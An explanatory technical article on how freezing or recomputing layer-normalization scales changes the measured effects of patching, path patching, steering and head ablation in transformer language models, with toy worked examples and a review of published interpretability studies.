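# Freezing or recomputing layer normalization in patching and steering experiments

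## How an intervention changes every later layer norm

Transformers, the networks behind GPT-2, Llama and nearly every current language model, take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token they compute a score, the logit, for every token that could come next, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which internal parts of such a network produce a given output. Their basic experiment is an intervention, in which they change one internal vector partway through a run, let the rest of the computation continue, and measure how the logits change.

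Patching and steering experiments edit the vector running through a model. Before a layer reads that vector, layer normalization (layer norm) divides it by a number proportional to its length. An edit usually changes the vector's length and therefore this number, which also rescales the parts of the vector the researcher didn't edit. The researcher can let the model recompute the number or freeze it at its value from before the edit. The same edit can have effects of different sizes under the two choices, and sometimes of opposite sign.

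### The residual stream and the layer norm

The residual stream is a vector at each token position. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up for that token, and every layer adds its output. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Attention heads copy information from one token's stream into another's. MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) work on each position separately, through a bank of neurons. A "component" is anything that adds to the stream, whether a head, a whole MLP, a single neuron or the embedding. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per token in the vocabulary, converts the stream into logits.

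If the last step were only a matrix multiplication, attribution would be easy. Each logit would split into one share per component, and removing a component from the final stream would remove its share and nothing else. Layer norm spoils this. For a stream $x$ with $d$ coordinates, and with $S$ for the denominator, the formula that Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, use is

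$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{S(x)} \odot \gamma + \beta, \qquad S(x) = \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon}$$

where $m(x)$ is the average of the coordinates, $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is their variance, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The operation centres the stream by subtracting the average, divides it by the scale $S$, then multiplies by a gain $\gamma$ and adds a bias $\beta$. Training sets the gain and the bias, and they stay the same for every input.

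The division is the only nonlinear step in layer normalization. Centring multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, which *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization* (2026) writes as $P = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\mathsf T}$, and this removes the vector's component along $\mathbf{1} = (1, 1, \dots, 1)$. The gain and bias are a fixed multiplication and a fixed addition. Elhage and colleagues conclude that everything except the division can be merged into the weights of neighbouring layers without changing the model's output, and interpretability researchers routinely "fold" it in this way. The division can't be folded because a layer norm calculates its scale afresh from each vector it receives, whereas batch normalization uses a stored average and variance after training and can be folded completely, as Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at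 Inference Time* (2025).

Apart from $\epsilon$, the scale equals the length of the centred stream divided by $\sqrt{d}$. Doubling the stream's length therefore doubles the scale and leaves the layer norm's output unchanged. Many newer models, such as Llama, use RMSNorm, which skips the centring and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates. The argument still holds because the divisor is proportional to the stream's length. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, note that the rescaling they study works the same way under RMSNorm.

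GPT-2 small has 25 layer norms, one before each of its 12 attention layers, one before each of its 12 MLPs and one before the unembedding. An edit to the residual stream as it enters the seventh block passes through 13 of them at that token position alone, and attention then carries its effects to later positions, where more scales change. Baroni and colleagues describe the scale as a link from each component to almost every component downstream. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) compares this to a zero-sum game. Enlarging one component's output makes the layer norm shrink all the others in proportion, and removing it usually makes the others larger.

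### Kinds of intervention, kinds of effect

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with the value it had on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". For example, the researcher saves one MLP's output on the Louvre prompt, inserts it into the run on the Colosseum prompt, and checks whether the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris".

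A patch of that kind normally affects every later component. Path patching passes the changed output of one component, the sender, only to later components that the researcher chooses, the receivers. It can distinguish a head that affects the model's output directly from one that affects it only through another head, which ordinary patching cannot do.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with a zero vector, mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on an unrelated text. The length of the residual stream can differ considerably depending on which replacement is used.

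In steering, the researcher instead adds a vector to the residual stream while the model generates text, to push the output towards some behaviour or topic. The added vector is the steering vector, a direction the researcher has chosen, multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha$ (the steering strength). For this and every other edit, the norm ratio is the length of the stream after the edit divided by its length before.

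The total effect of an intervention is the full change in the output when everything after the edited component runs again on the changed stream. The direct effect is the part that passes through no later attention head or MLP, only down the stream to the unembedding. The trouble is that the final layer norm lies on that route, and researchers disagree about whether its response counts. Rushing and Nanda measure direct effects with the scale from the unmodified run, and Stolfo and colleagues also hold the denominator still. Baroni and colleagues subtract the component's output $c$ from the final stream $r$ and let the final layer norm respond:

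$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(r) - W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(r - c)$$

They call the version with the stored scale direct logit attribution. It divides $c$ by the scale computed from the full stream $r$, then projects the result onto the logits. So "direct effect" refers to two different quantities in this literature, and a reported number is hard to interpret without knowing whether the final scale was stored or recomputed.

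### Frozen and recomputed normalization

With recomputed normalization, each layer norm after the intervention calculates its scale from the changed residual stream, as the model does by default. With frozen normalization, the researcher first runs the model without the edit and stores each layer norm's scale at each token position, then runs it again with the edit, using the stored scales instead of recomputing them.

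In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) replayed ablated runs of GPT-2 small with the layer norm denominators from the clean run. They were searching for backup heads, attention heads that take over a job when the heads that usually do it are missing. With the clean denominators, their method separated the known backup heads from other heads better, and its score rose from 0.941 to 0.983, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The equivalent in gradient-based methods is to treat the denominator as a constant during backpropagation.

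Freezing the layer norm scale doesn't change the unmodified run, because the stored scale is already the correct one. It does make layer norm linear. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses this linearity to apply layer norm separately to each term of the sum that makes up the residual stream.

A researcher can freeze the scale alone or also freeze the centring average $m(x)$, and write-ups often don't mention this choice. Suppose the intervention adds a vector $\delta$ to the stream. If only the scale is frozen, the gain and bias act on $(Px + P\delta)/S(x)$. If the average is frozen too, they act on $(Px + \delta)/S(x)$. The two differ in every coordinate by the average of $\delta$'s coordinates divided by $S(x)$.

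If $\delta$ adds 2 to every coordinate, the real model removes it at the next layer norm, and no later layer receives any of it. Freezing only the scale preserves this behaviour. Freezing the average as well lets all of $\delta$ through, and the next layer's weights may respond to it once the gain has stretched some coordinates more than others. The model cannot produce that effect by itself, which is a good reason to recompute the average, as Stolfo and colleagues do in their formula for the direct effect. The problem does not arise under RMSNorm, which has no centring, or when every component's output averages to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda mention that TransformerLens, a software library for these experiments, gives the residual stream a mean of zero by default. From here on, frozen normalization means that the scale is frozen and the centring is recomputed.

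### A worked example

A toy model with two coordinates shows the difference between the choices. Its layer norm only divides the vector by its length, and the logit of token T is the first coordinate of the result. The stream is the sum of component A = (4, 0), component B = (1, 5) and a remainder (3, 1). This sum is (8, 6), with length 10, so the logit of T is 8/10 = 0.80.

| Edit | Stream after the edit | Length | Logit of T, frozen | Logit of T, recomputed |
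|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (8, 6) | 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Remove A | (4, 6) | 7.21 | 0.40 | 0.555 |
| Remove B | (7, 1) | 7.07 | 0.70 | 0.990 |
| Remove the remainder | (5, 5) | 7.07 | 0.50 | 0.707 |

Removing A lowers the logit by 0.40 with the scale frozen but by only 0.245 with it recomputed. Without A, the residual stream vector is shorter, so the recomputed layer norm divides by a smaller number. This scales up the rest of the logit and offsets part of the drop.

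B writes a little towards T (its first coordinate is 1) and a lot in a direction that T's logit ignores (its second coordinate is 5). With the scale frozen, removing B takes away only its small contribution to T, and the logit falls to 0.70. With the scale recomputed, the numerator drops by an eighth but the denominator drops by 29%, so the logit rises to 0.990. Whether B supports T therefore depends on whether the question includes B's effect on the scale. B's direct contribution raises T's logit, but B also makes the stream longer, which lowers the logit by more.

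In the frozen column, the losses from removing A, B and the remainder are 0.40, 0.10 and 0.30, which add up to the full logit of 0.80. These are the shares that direct logit attribution would report. The recomputed changes are −0.245, +0.190 and −0.093, which add up to −0.148, a number with no obvious meaning. Recomputing also ranks the components differently, which matters when an experiment is meant to find the important ones. B has the smallest effect of the three when frozen and the second largest when recomputed.

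### One factor for all logits at the final layer norm

Removing something from the last layer changes only the input to the final layer norm, because no heads or MLPs come later. Freezing divides the edited residual stream by the clean run's scale, $S$, and recomputing divides it by the scale after the edit, $S'$. Ignoring the bias, each token's recomputed logit is therefore its frozen logit multiplied by $S/S'$.

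This factor is positive and the same for the whole vocabulary, so it cannot change the order of the tokens. If the toy model has a second token, U, whose logit is the second coordinate, then after A is removed the logits of T and U are 0.40 and 0.60 with the scale frozen, and 0.555 and 0.832 with it recomputed. U has the higher logit in both cases. The probabilities do differ, because multiplying all logits by a number above 1 makes the softmax distribution more peaked, as lowering the sampling temperature does.

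The factor $S/S'$ multiplies the edited logit but not the clean one, so recomputing can reverse the sign of the change from the clean run. If a token's clean logit is $\ell$ and its frozen logit after the edit is $f$, the frozen change is $f - \ell$ and the recomputed change is $(S/S')f - \ell$. The two have opposite signs exactly when $\ell$ lies between $f$ and $(S/S')f$. For the removal of B, the clean logit of 0.80 lies between the frozen 0.70 and the recomputed 0.990, so the signs disagree. For the removal of A, the frozen 0.40 and the recomputed 0.555 are both below 0.80, so the changes differ only in size. Rushing and Nanda use the same two scales to split the logit change for ablated heads into a rescaling part and a component part. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measuring the logit difference between two tokens, but this does not remove the factor, which multiplies differences just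 as it multiplies single logits.

The factor $S/S'$ also varies across token positions and texts, so the average recomputed effect over a dataset is not just the average frozen effect rescaled.

The rule about order can fail when the layer norm has a learned bias $\beta$. The layer norm adds $\beta$ after the division, so the bias's contribution to the logits does not change with the scale. If the bias adds 0.25 to T's logit and nothing to U's, then after A is removed, T leads by 0.65 to 0.60 with the frozen scale, but U leads by 0.832 to 0.805 with the recomputed one. The order can reverse this way only when the two logits are close, and it cannot reverse with an RMSNorm that has no learned bias.

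### Inner layer norms feed nonlinear steps

There is no common factor earlier in the model, because inner layer norms feed into attention scores and MLP neurons, and neither responds in proportion to its input.

An attention head scores each pair of positions by taking the dot product of a query vector from the attending token and a key vector from the token it might attend to. A softmax over these scores determines how much the head copies from each source token. Both vectors are computed from normalized streams, so, ignoring bias terms, each score is divided by the scale at the attending position and by the scale at the source position. If the scale changes at the attending position, all of that position's scores are multiplied by the same factor, so the head's attention becomes more or less concentrated but the ranking of source tokens stays the same. If the scale changes at a source position,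 only that token's score changes, which can alter the ranking.

Suppose that two source tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.8, which give them 55% and 45% of the head's attention. A researcher adds to the first token's stream a vector that the head's key matrix maps to zero but that makes the stream 1.25 times as long (for example, a vector at right angles to the stream and three quarters of its length). Frozen normalization leaves the attention unchanged, but recomputed normalization lowers the first score to 1.6, which changes the shares to 45% and 55%.

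MLP neurons have thresholds. In the formula from Stolfo and colleagues, the MLP multiplies the normalized stream by a weight matrix, adds a learned bias to each neuron and applies a nonlinear function, typically GeLU, which sends clearly negative inputs to nearly zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. Suppose a neuron's weights produce 2.0 from the normalized stream and its bias is −1.5. Its input to GeLU is 0.5 and its activation is 0.346. Now suppose the same kind of edit lengthens the stream by a factor of 1.25. With layer norm frozen, the activation would stay at 0.346, because the added vector has no component along the neuron's input weights. With layer norm recomputed, the weights produce 1.6, the input to GeLU is 0.1 and the activation is 0.054. A 20% drop in what the weights produce has removed 84% of the neuron's output.

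The head and the neuron then write these altered outputs back into the stream. Later layers receive a vector that differs in both content and length, so their own scales change again, and by the unembedding the frozen and recomputed runs may favour different tokens. Elhage and colleagues warn that even without nonlinear layers in between, the contributions of paths that go through different sets of layer norms are hard to compare, because each path has its own product of scales.

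Freezing the inner scales removes this channel, but it also gives later layers vectors of nonstandard length, which they never received in training. In the toy example, the stream without A has length 0.72 after the frozen division, instead of 1. A neuron's response to that input may reflect the unusual length as well as the missing component.

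## Path patching in GPT-2 small: what is held fixed and what is recomputed

In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the name that hasn't been repeated. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) call this task indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They invented path patching and used it to trace most of GPT-2 small's performance on the task to 26 attention heads. They measure performance by the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one, which averages 3.56 over 100,000 such prompts.

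The treatment of layer norm varies across work on path patching. The original algorithm recomputes the scale, other calculations in the same paper leave it out, and later work also called path patching defines a "direct" path differently.

### The four passes

Path patching uses two prompts: the original and the ABC prompt, which has the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no single name is the obvious answer. The researcher picks one attention head as the sender and one or more receivers. A receiver is either the query, key or value input of some later heads, or the final residual stream.

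1. Pass A runs the model on the ABC prompt and stores its activations.
2. Pass B does the same for the original prompt.
3. Pass C runs the original prompt again. The sender gets its output from pass A and all other heads get theirs from pass B. The MLPs and layer norms compute as usual from the stream that reaches them. At each receiver, the researcher saves the value that this altered run produces.
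4. Pass D runs the original prompt a last time, with the saved values inserted at the receivers. Everything after the receivers computes normally, including the later heads.

The change in logit difference between pass D and the unmodified model measures how much the path matters. Wang and colleagues average it over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

They use the word "freeze" for holding the heads' outputs in pass C. It doesn't refer to layer norm scales, which pass C recomputes.

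Suppose the sender is in layer 7 and the receiver is the query of a head in layer 9. In pass C, the sender's new output changes the residual stream, and MLPs 7 and 8 run again on the changed stream, each after a layer norm with a new scale. The layer norm before the layer 9 attention also computes a new scale, which affects the receiver's query. Pass D inserts only this query. In an ordinary run, the queries, keys and values of all 12 heads in the layer use the same layer norm output, so a new scale would affect all of them. In pass D, only the chosen query reflects the new scale, while the head's own keys and values and the other 11 heads still use the old one.

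### What a "direct" effect includes

To measure a head's direct effect on the output, Wang and colleagues make the final residual stream the receiver. Pass D then applies the final layer norm and the unembedding to the stream from pass C, recomputing the final scale. Every MLP after the sender has already responded to the change. A head in layer 9 has three MLPs after it (9, 10 and 11), and its signal can pass through any subset of them, so eight routes count as direct, compared with 4,096 for a head in layer 0.

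These MLP routes can carry most of an effect. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Their version of path patching treats each MLP as a separate component, so patching the direct path from MLP 10 to the logits does not change the input to layer 11. Performance fell by 14% when they patched only MLP 8's direct path, compared with 39% when they patched its paths through the later MLPs. Under the 2022 definition, both kinds of path would be direct.

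Recomputing the final scale adds a different ambiguity, because a patch can raise the logit difference just by shortening the final stream. In the 2022 experiment, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer 9, head 6, and so on) caused a large drop in the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 caused a large rise. Wang and colleagues call the first three heads name movers, because they copy the correct name to the output, and the other two negative name movers. If a patch shortened the stream enough to lower the scale by 5%, the average logit difference would rise from 3.56 to about 3.75 with no change in what the heads had written about the names.

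For heads 10.7 and 11.10, there is separate evidence that the effect isn't just rescaling. Wang and colleagues multiplied name representations by each head's weights and checked which tokens the result favoured. With the sign reversed, the two heads' outputs had the input name among the top five tokens in 98% of cases, against 12% for an average head. This test measures the direction in which a head writes, since a common scale barely affects the ranking of tokens. For a head with a small positive or negative effect and no such test, the path patching result alone can't show whether the effect comes from the direction in which the head writes or from rescaling.

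Holding the other heads fixed prevents GPT-2 small's backup heads from responding in pass C, because their outputs come from pass B. The layer norms can still respond, so their compensation remains in the measurement.

### Where the frozen scale came from

The frozen-scale convention grew out of reading a component's output as a list of token scores. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens, which multiplies an internal vector by the unembedding matrix. A year later, Elhage and colleagues argued that the rest of layer norm can be folded into neighboring weights, leaving only the scale unknown at each token position. A researcher can read that scale from the model's run on a given prompt. Their analysis set layer norm aside, so it contains the argument for using a stored scale but no experiment with one.

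Wang and colleagues used projections of this kind alongside path patching. For each name mover head, they plotted the dot product of its output with a name's unembedding vector against the head's attention to that name, and found a correlation above 0.81 over 500 samples. They acknowledge in a footnote that the dot products are not properly scaled because they skip the final layer norm. They also tried some approximations that included it, which were complicated and gave similar plots. Their paper, which introduced path patching, thus recomputes the scale for its causal measurements but omits it from its projections.

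On a single prompt, omitting the scale instead of freezing it changes every component's projection by the same factor (leaving aside centring and the learned gain), so the ranking of components stays the same. Across prompts the factor varies, and a component can look stronger on some prompts only because its projection was not divided by the larger scale there. Direct logit attribution avoids this by using the scale from the unmodified run. By 2023 and 2024, circuit studies by Bricken and colleagues, McDougall and colleagues, and Kissane and colleagues were treating layer norms as linear, which became known as freezing LayerNorm. The convention seems to owe more to this gradual practice than to any one founding paper. Freezing is an approximation if the quantity of interest is the recomputed effect, and Baroni and colleagues put the average gap at around 50% for the heads of GPT-2 small.

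### The general formulation

*Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extends the method from one sender to any set of paths. The paper represents the model as a graph in which nodes are functions and edges carry values. When several later nodes use the same output, the method gives each of them its own copy of the part of the graph that produced it, so every path from input to output starts at its own copy of the input. A hypothesis is a set of paths thought to matter. Those paths get the reference text and all the others get a different text. If the hypothesis is right, the output shouldn't change much.

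This reverses the 2022 experiment, in which the researcher patches a path and looks for a large effect. It also means most of the residual stream may come from the other text.

Path patching treats layer norm like any other operation, so the layer norm before an attention head is on the path whenever the head is. For example, one experiment tested how induction heads work in a two-layer model without MLPs. An induction head continues a repeated pattern: if "Nathan" appeared earlier in a text, the model completes a second "N" with "athan". One hypothesis was that the head's query depends only on the current token, not on the first attention layer's output. To test it, the experiment computed the query from the token's embedding in the reference text and the outputs of all eight first-layer heads on the other text. The layer norm before the second layer is on the path, so it is applied to the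 sum of these and its scale is computed from a residual stream that neither text would produce alone.

The hypothesis explained 48.7% of the effect, where 0% is as bad as claiming that the induction heads don't matter. Letting the first-layer heads use the current token too raised the figure to 72.6%. The remaining gap could come partly from real information from earlier tokens and partly from a query with the wrong scale. The experiment can't separate these two contributions, because the first-layer heads influence the query both through what they write and through the scale.

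Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues allow any rewriting of the graph that leaves the output unchanged on every input, such as splitting an attention layer into heads or an activation into its average and a remainder. A researcher could also split a layer norm into one node that calculates the scale and another that divides by it. Feeding the reference text to the scale node would then give exactly frozen normalization, as one hypothesis among others. They describe no experiment of this kind, so the scale is recomputed in their published results.

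### Two ways to change a receiver's input

Take a receiver inside the network, and let $x$ be the stream it normally reads. Patching the sender adds a vector $\delta$ to this stream. The researcher can run the layer norm on the changed stream, or can add $\delta$ and divide by the cached scale. Without the gain and the bias, the receiver then gets

$$\text{renormalized: } \frac{P(x+\delta)}{S(x+\delta)} \qquad\qquad \text{cached: } \frac{P(x+\delta)}{S(x)}$$

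The two inputs have the same numerator, so the renormalized input equals the input computed with the cached scale multiplied by $k = S(x)/S(x+\delta)$. This factor is below 1 if the patch lengthens the centred stream and above 1 if it shortens it. Its effect depends on the kind of receiver. The table ignores bias terms except where noted.

| Receiver | Effect with the cached scale | What renormalizing adds |
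|---|---|---|
| Query | Each source token's score moves by what the sender wrote | All of the head's scores at that position are multiplied by $k$ |
| Key at one source token | Only that token's score moves | That one score is multiplied by $k$, which can reorder the tokens |
| Value at one source token | The vector that the head copies from that token changes | The copied vector is multiplied by $k$, and the attention stays the same |
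| MLP neuron | The neuron's weighted input moves | The weighted input is multiplied by $k$ before the neuron's bias is added |

Suppose a head gives two source tokens scores of 3.0 and 1.0, so 88% of its attention goes to the first. Patching a sender's output lowers only the first score, by 1.0. With the cached scale, the scores are 2.0 and 1.0, and the first token gets 73% of the attention. If the patch also makes the residual stream vector 1.25 times as long, recomputing the scale gives scores of 1.6 and 0.8, and the share falls to 69%. If the patch instead shortens the vector to 0.8 of its length, the scores are 2.5 and 1.25, and the share is 78%. These shares differ only because of the scale, since the patch lowers the first score by 1.0 at the cached scale in all three cases.

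The difference between freezing and recomputing the scale matters most when the sender writes nothing that the receiver reads. The path then has an effect only if the scale is recomputed, as in the earlier examples of a head and a neuron. A search for important connections that recomputes the scale could therefore connect one head with a large output to many parts of the model. These connections are real in the sense that the model does behave this way, but they don't show that the receiver uses the sender's information, because any other vector with the same effect on the scale would do the same to the receiver. Using the cached scale hides these connections entirely, which is a fault if the researcher wants to predict what the model would do.

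### Additivity

Shares of an effect are useful when they add up. Heimersheim and Nanda favour the logit difference partly because each component contributes to it additively, "up to layer norm". The toy model with a stream of (8, 6) shows how much that qualification matters.

| Removed | Change in T's logit, frozen | Change in T's logit, recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.40 | −0.245 |
| B | −0.10 | +0.190 |
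| Sum of the two rows above | −0.50 | −0.055 |
| A and B together | −0.50 | +0.149 |

After both removals the stream is (3, 1). The frozen logit is 3/10 = 0.30, a fall of 0.50 from the clean 0.80, which equals the sum of the separate frozen effects. The recomputed logit is 3/√10 = 0.949, which is higher than the clean logit even though the separate recomputed effects add up to a small fall. The recomputed effect of removing a component depends on which others have already been removed. Removing A lowers the logit by 0.245 if B is still present, but by only 0.041 if B has been removed.

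The recomputed numbers correctly describe the effect of removing each component from the toy model, but a researcher can't infer from a ranking of the individual effects what removing several components together will do.

When the layer normalization scale is frozen, contributions from several senders sum at a query, a key or a neuron's weighted input. They no longer sum after the attention softmax or the neuron's activation function, whether the scale is frozen or recomputed. If patches change both a query and a key, the attention score also includes the product of the two changes, which can't be attributed to either sender alone.

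Recomputed effects come close to adding up when the edits are small. For a token with clean logit $\ell$, a small change $\delta$ to the final stream gives, in the toy model,

$$\text{recomputed change} \approx \text{frozen change} - \ell\,\frac{x\cdot\delta}{\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

Both terms on the right are proportional to $\delta$, so the effects of small edits sum. Removing a tenth of A changes the recomputed logit by −0.015, removing a tenth of B changes it by +0.021, and removing both tenths changes it by +0.006, which is nearly the sum. The frozen changes are −0.04, −0.01 and −0.05. Recomputed effects that add up are therefore a sign of small edits, but they don't show that the recomputed and frozen effects agree, since the joint effects here have opposite signs.

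### The greater-than check

Hanna and colleagues ran a test of this sort on real neurons, after using path patching to find the parts of GPT-2 small that matter for the year task. They chose path patching because it shows what causes the model's behaviour. For each component, they replaced the input with one from the same sentence ending in the start year "01", which should make the component favour years that are too early. They used the logit lens to see what the components write. They kept it in the main text for consistency, including with earlier work, even though it skips the final layer norm and could mislead about sizes.

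An appendix checks the logit lens against path patching by patching the direct path from a neuron to the logits and subtracting the new year logits from those of the unmodified model. Both sets of logits have been through layer normalization, so the difference is in ordinary logit units, which the paper claims as the advantage of path patching. The check covered the three most important of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10. The resulting heatmaps of start years against candidate end years looked essentially identical to those of the logit lens, apart from the size of the values.

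For the top ten neurons they compared three things:

- the sum of the neurons' logit lens outputs
- the sum of their separate direct effects
- the direct effect of patching all ten at once

The summed and joint direct effects were reportedly identical, and the logit lens version differed only in magnitude. All three showed an imperfect form of greater-than that no single neuron produces.

The small-edit formula predicts this agreement between summed and joint effects. Patching ten neurons out of thousands with activations from a prompt that differs in two digits should hardly change the length of the final stream. So this part of the result gives little evidence about the effect of removing a whole head or MLP.

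The match with the logit lens is stronger evidence. The correction term in the formula is proportional to the clean logit, and the clean logits already favour the years after the start year. If rescaling dominated, a neuron that only changed the stream's length would appear to compute greater-than on its own. The individual neurons show no such pattern under either method, so the direct effects must come mainly from what the neurons write. Hanna and colleagues compared the heatmaps by eye and did not measure the remaining difference. They say their results for whole MLPs and heads are also reproducible, but they present comparisons only for neurons.

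### Current tools

These papers date from 2022 and 2023 and study models that are very small by present standards. The largest model Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Newer tools use the same terms without a settled convention. The 2024 patching guide by Heimersheim and Nanda says that a path patch should affect only a single target component, which rules out the MLP routes of the original algorithm. This restriction is useful, as the guide explains, because it distinguishes a head that works only through another component from one that influences the output directly while the other component boosts or dampens the signal. The 2022 algorithm can't tell the two apart when the other component is an MLP. The guide doesn't specify whether to freeze the scale.

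Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, isolate a single path from the input embedding to the logits. At each component $b$ on the path they calculate the change in its output as

$$\Delta m_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta m_a) - f_b(x_b)$$

where $x_b$ is the component's clean input and $\Delta m_a$ is the change from the component before it. They pass on only this difference, so the effect doesn't spread to components off the path. Their description doesn't discuss layer norm. If the function $f_b$ includes the layer norm in front of the component, the scale is recomputed at every step, from a stream in which only this path has changed. If a programmer leaves the scale out of $f_b$ and supplies the stored one, the same formula gives the frozen version.

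On indirect object identification, their method recovered 97.5% of the components in the 2022 circuit but only 47.6% of its connections. They attribute the low figure to the very large number of possible connections. Different definitions of a path would also affect connections more than components, though the paper doesn't test this.

TransformerLens lets researchers either freeze or recompute layer norm. Its activation cache stores each layer norm's scale, one number per prompt and token position. Its function for reading out the accumulated residual stream applies layer norm only if the user asks for it. When a researcher overwrites a head's output in an otherwise normal run, every later layer norm recomputes its scale. To freeze those scales, the researcher also has to overwrite them.

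## Ablating attention heads: how much of the model's apparent repair is rescaling

When a researcher ablates an attention head, the output often changes by less than the head's direct effect predicts, which is known as self-repair. GPT-2 small shows this clearly on the indirect object task. Gong and colleagues zero-ablated the three name mover heads, whose direct effects together contributed 2.52 to the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one. The difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

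Apparent repair complicates any study that ranks components by ablation, since a small change can mean either that a head does little or that something else compensates for its loss. Later heads and MLPs can compensate by changing what they write to the residual stream. Layer norms can also compensate, because they divide the stream by its length, which the ablation has changed.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using factual prompts such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top token, using the final normalization scale from the unmodified run. They compared this with the change in the logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts. They expected ablation to have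 the larger effect because it also deprives later layers of the output, but its effect was smaller for most prompts and layers. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, layer 20 contributed more to the top token, and late MLPs pushed its logit down less.

The two measures also use different final normalization scales, because the ablated model recomputes the scale. The gap between the measures therefore includes the effect of rescaling as well as the response of later layers.

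### Measuring self-repair head by head

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

$\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token when the head is ablated and the rest of the model runs as usual. $\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on that token, computed with the normalization scale from the unmodified run. If nothing downstream responds, the two are equal and self-repair is zero.

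Rushing and Nanda use resample ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on unrelated text. That output rarely favours the same token, so the new direct effect is usually close to zero. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A negative value for a head with a positive direct effect means that the later components did worse without it. They call this downstream breakage and leave it aside.

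Rushing and Nanda tested several sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, along with GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Llama-7B. They used text from The Pile, Pythia's training dataset, with 1 million tokens for the Pythia and GPT-2 models and fewer for Llama-7B. A typical head has a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so an average over all tokens would be mostly noise. For each head, they therefore kept the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest, about 20,000 out of a million.

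In every model, many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was partial and noisy. For a single head, repair ranged from almost none of the direct effect on some tokens to more than all of it on others. Some heads in Pythia-410M showed no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit.

In each Pythia block, the attention heads and the MLP read the same residual stream in parallel, so no head or MLP comes after the heads in the last block. Those heads still showed self-repair, which only the final layer norm could have produced. Rushing and Nanda had expected nearly all self-repair to come from heads and MLPs.

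### The formula for rescaling

Let $r$ be the final residual stream and $w$ the direction that reads off the correct token's logit, with the centring and gain folded in and the bias left out. The clean logit is $r \cdot w / S$. Ablating a head in the last block adds a vector $\Delta H$ to the stream and changes the scale from $S$ to $S'$, so

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \frac{(r + \Delta H)\cdot w}{S'} - \frac{r \cdot w}{S}$$

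Multiplying and dividing the first fraction by $S$ turns $r \cdot w / S$ back into the clean logit and $\Delta H \cdot w / S$ into the change in the head's direct effect:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \underbrace{\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit}}_{\text{rescaling of the existing logit}} + \underbrace{\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}}_{\text{rescaled loss from the head}}$$

If the ablation shortens the residual stream, $S/S'$ is above 1, which scales up both the original logit and the head's lost contribution to it. The growth in the original logit usually matters more, because that logit is the sum of every component's direct effect and the lost contribution comes from only one head.

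Removing A in the toy model lowers the scale from 10 to 7.21, so $S/S'$ is 1.387. Rescaling the existing logit of 0.80 contributes +0.3094, and the lost direct effect of 0.40 contributes −0.5547. Their sum is −0.2453, which matches the change calculated earlier.

Subtracting $\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$ from both sides gives the self-repair that comes from rescaling alone:

$$\text{self-repair} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}\right)$$

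The second bracket is the logit that remains after the ablation at the frozen scale. Rescaling therefore adds a fixed percentage of that logit, which for A is 38.7% of 0.40, or 0.155. The percentage depends on how much the ablation shortened the stream, not on what the head had contributed to the answer.

A ratio only slightly above 1 can matter because a logit is much larger than one head's share of it. Rushing and Nanda treat a head's direct effect as significant if it is above about 1, and it occasionally reaches 4, while the logits of two tokens can differ by about 10. If a gap of 10 remains after an ablation, a ratio of 1.02 widens it by 0.2.

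Calling this rescaling "repair" can be misleading, because it enlarges whatever preference remains in the stream, including a wrong one. In the toy model, token T leads token U by 0.20 on the clean run. Removing A with the scale frozen puts T behind by 0.20, and recomputing the scale puts it behind by 0.277. Rescaling therefore softens the damage to T's logit but worsens the damage to the difference between T and U.

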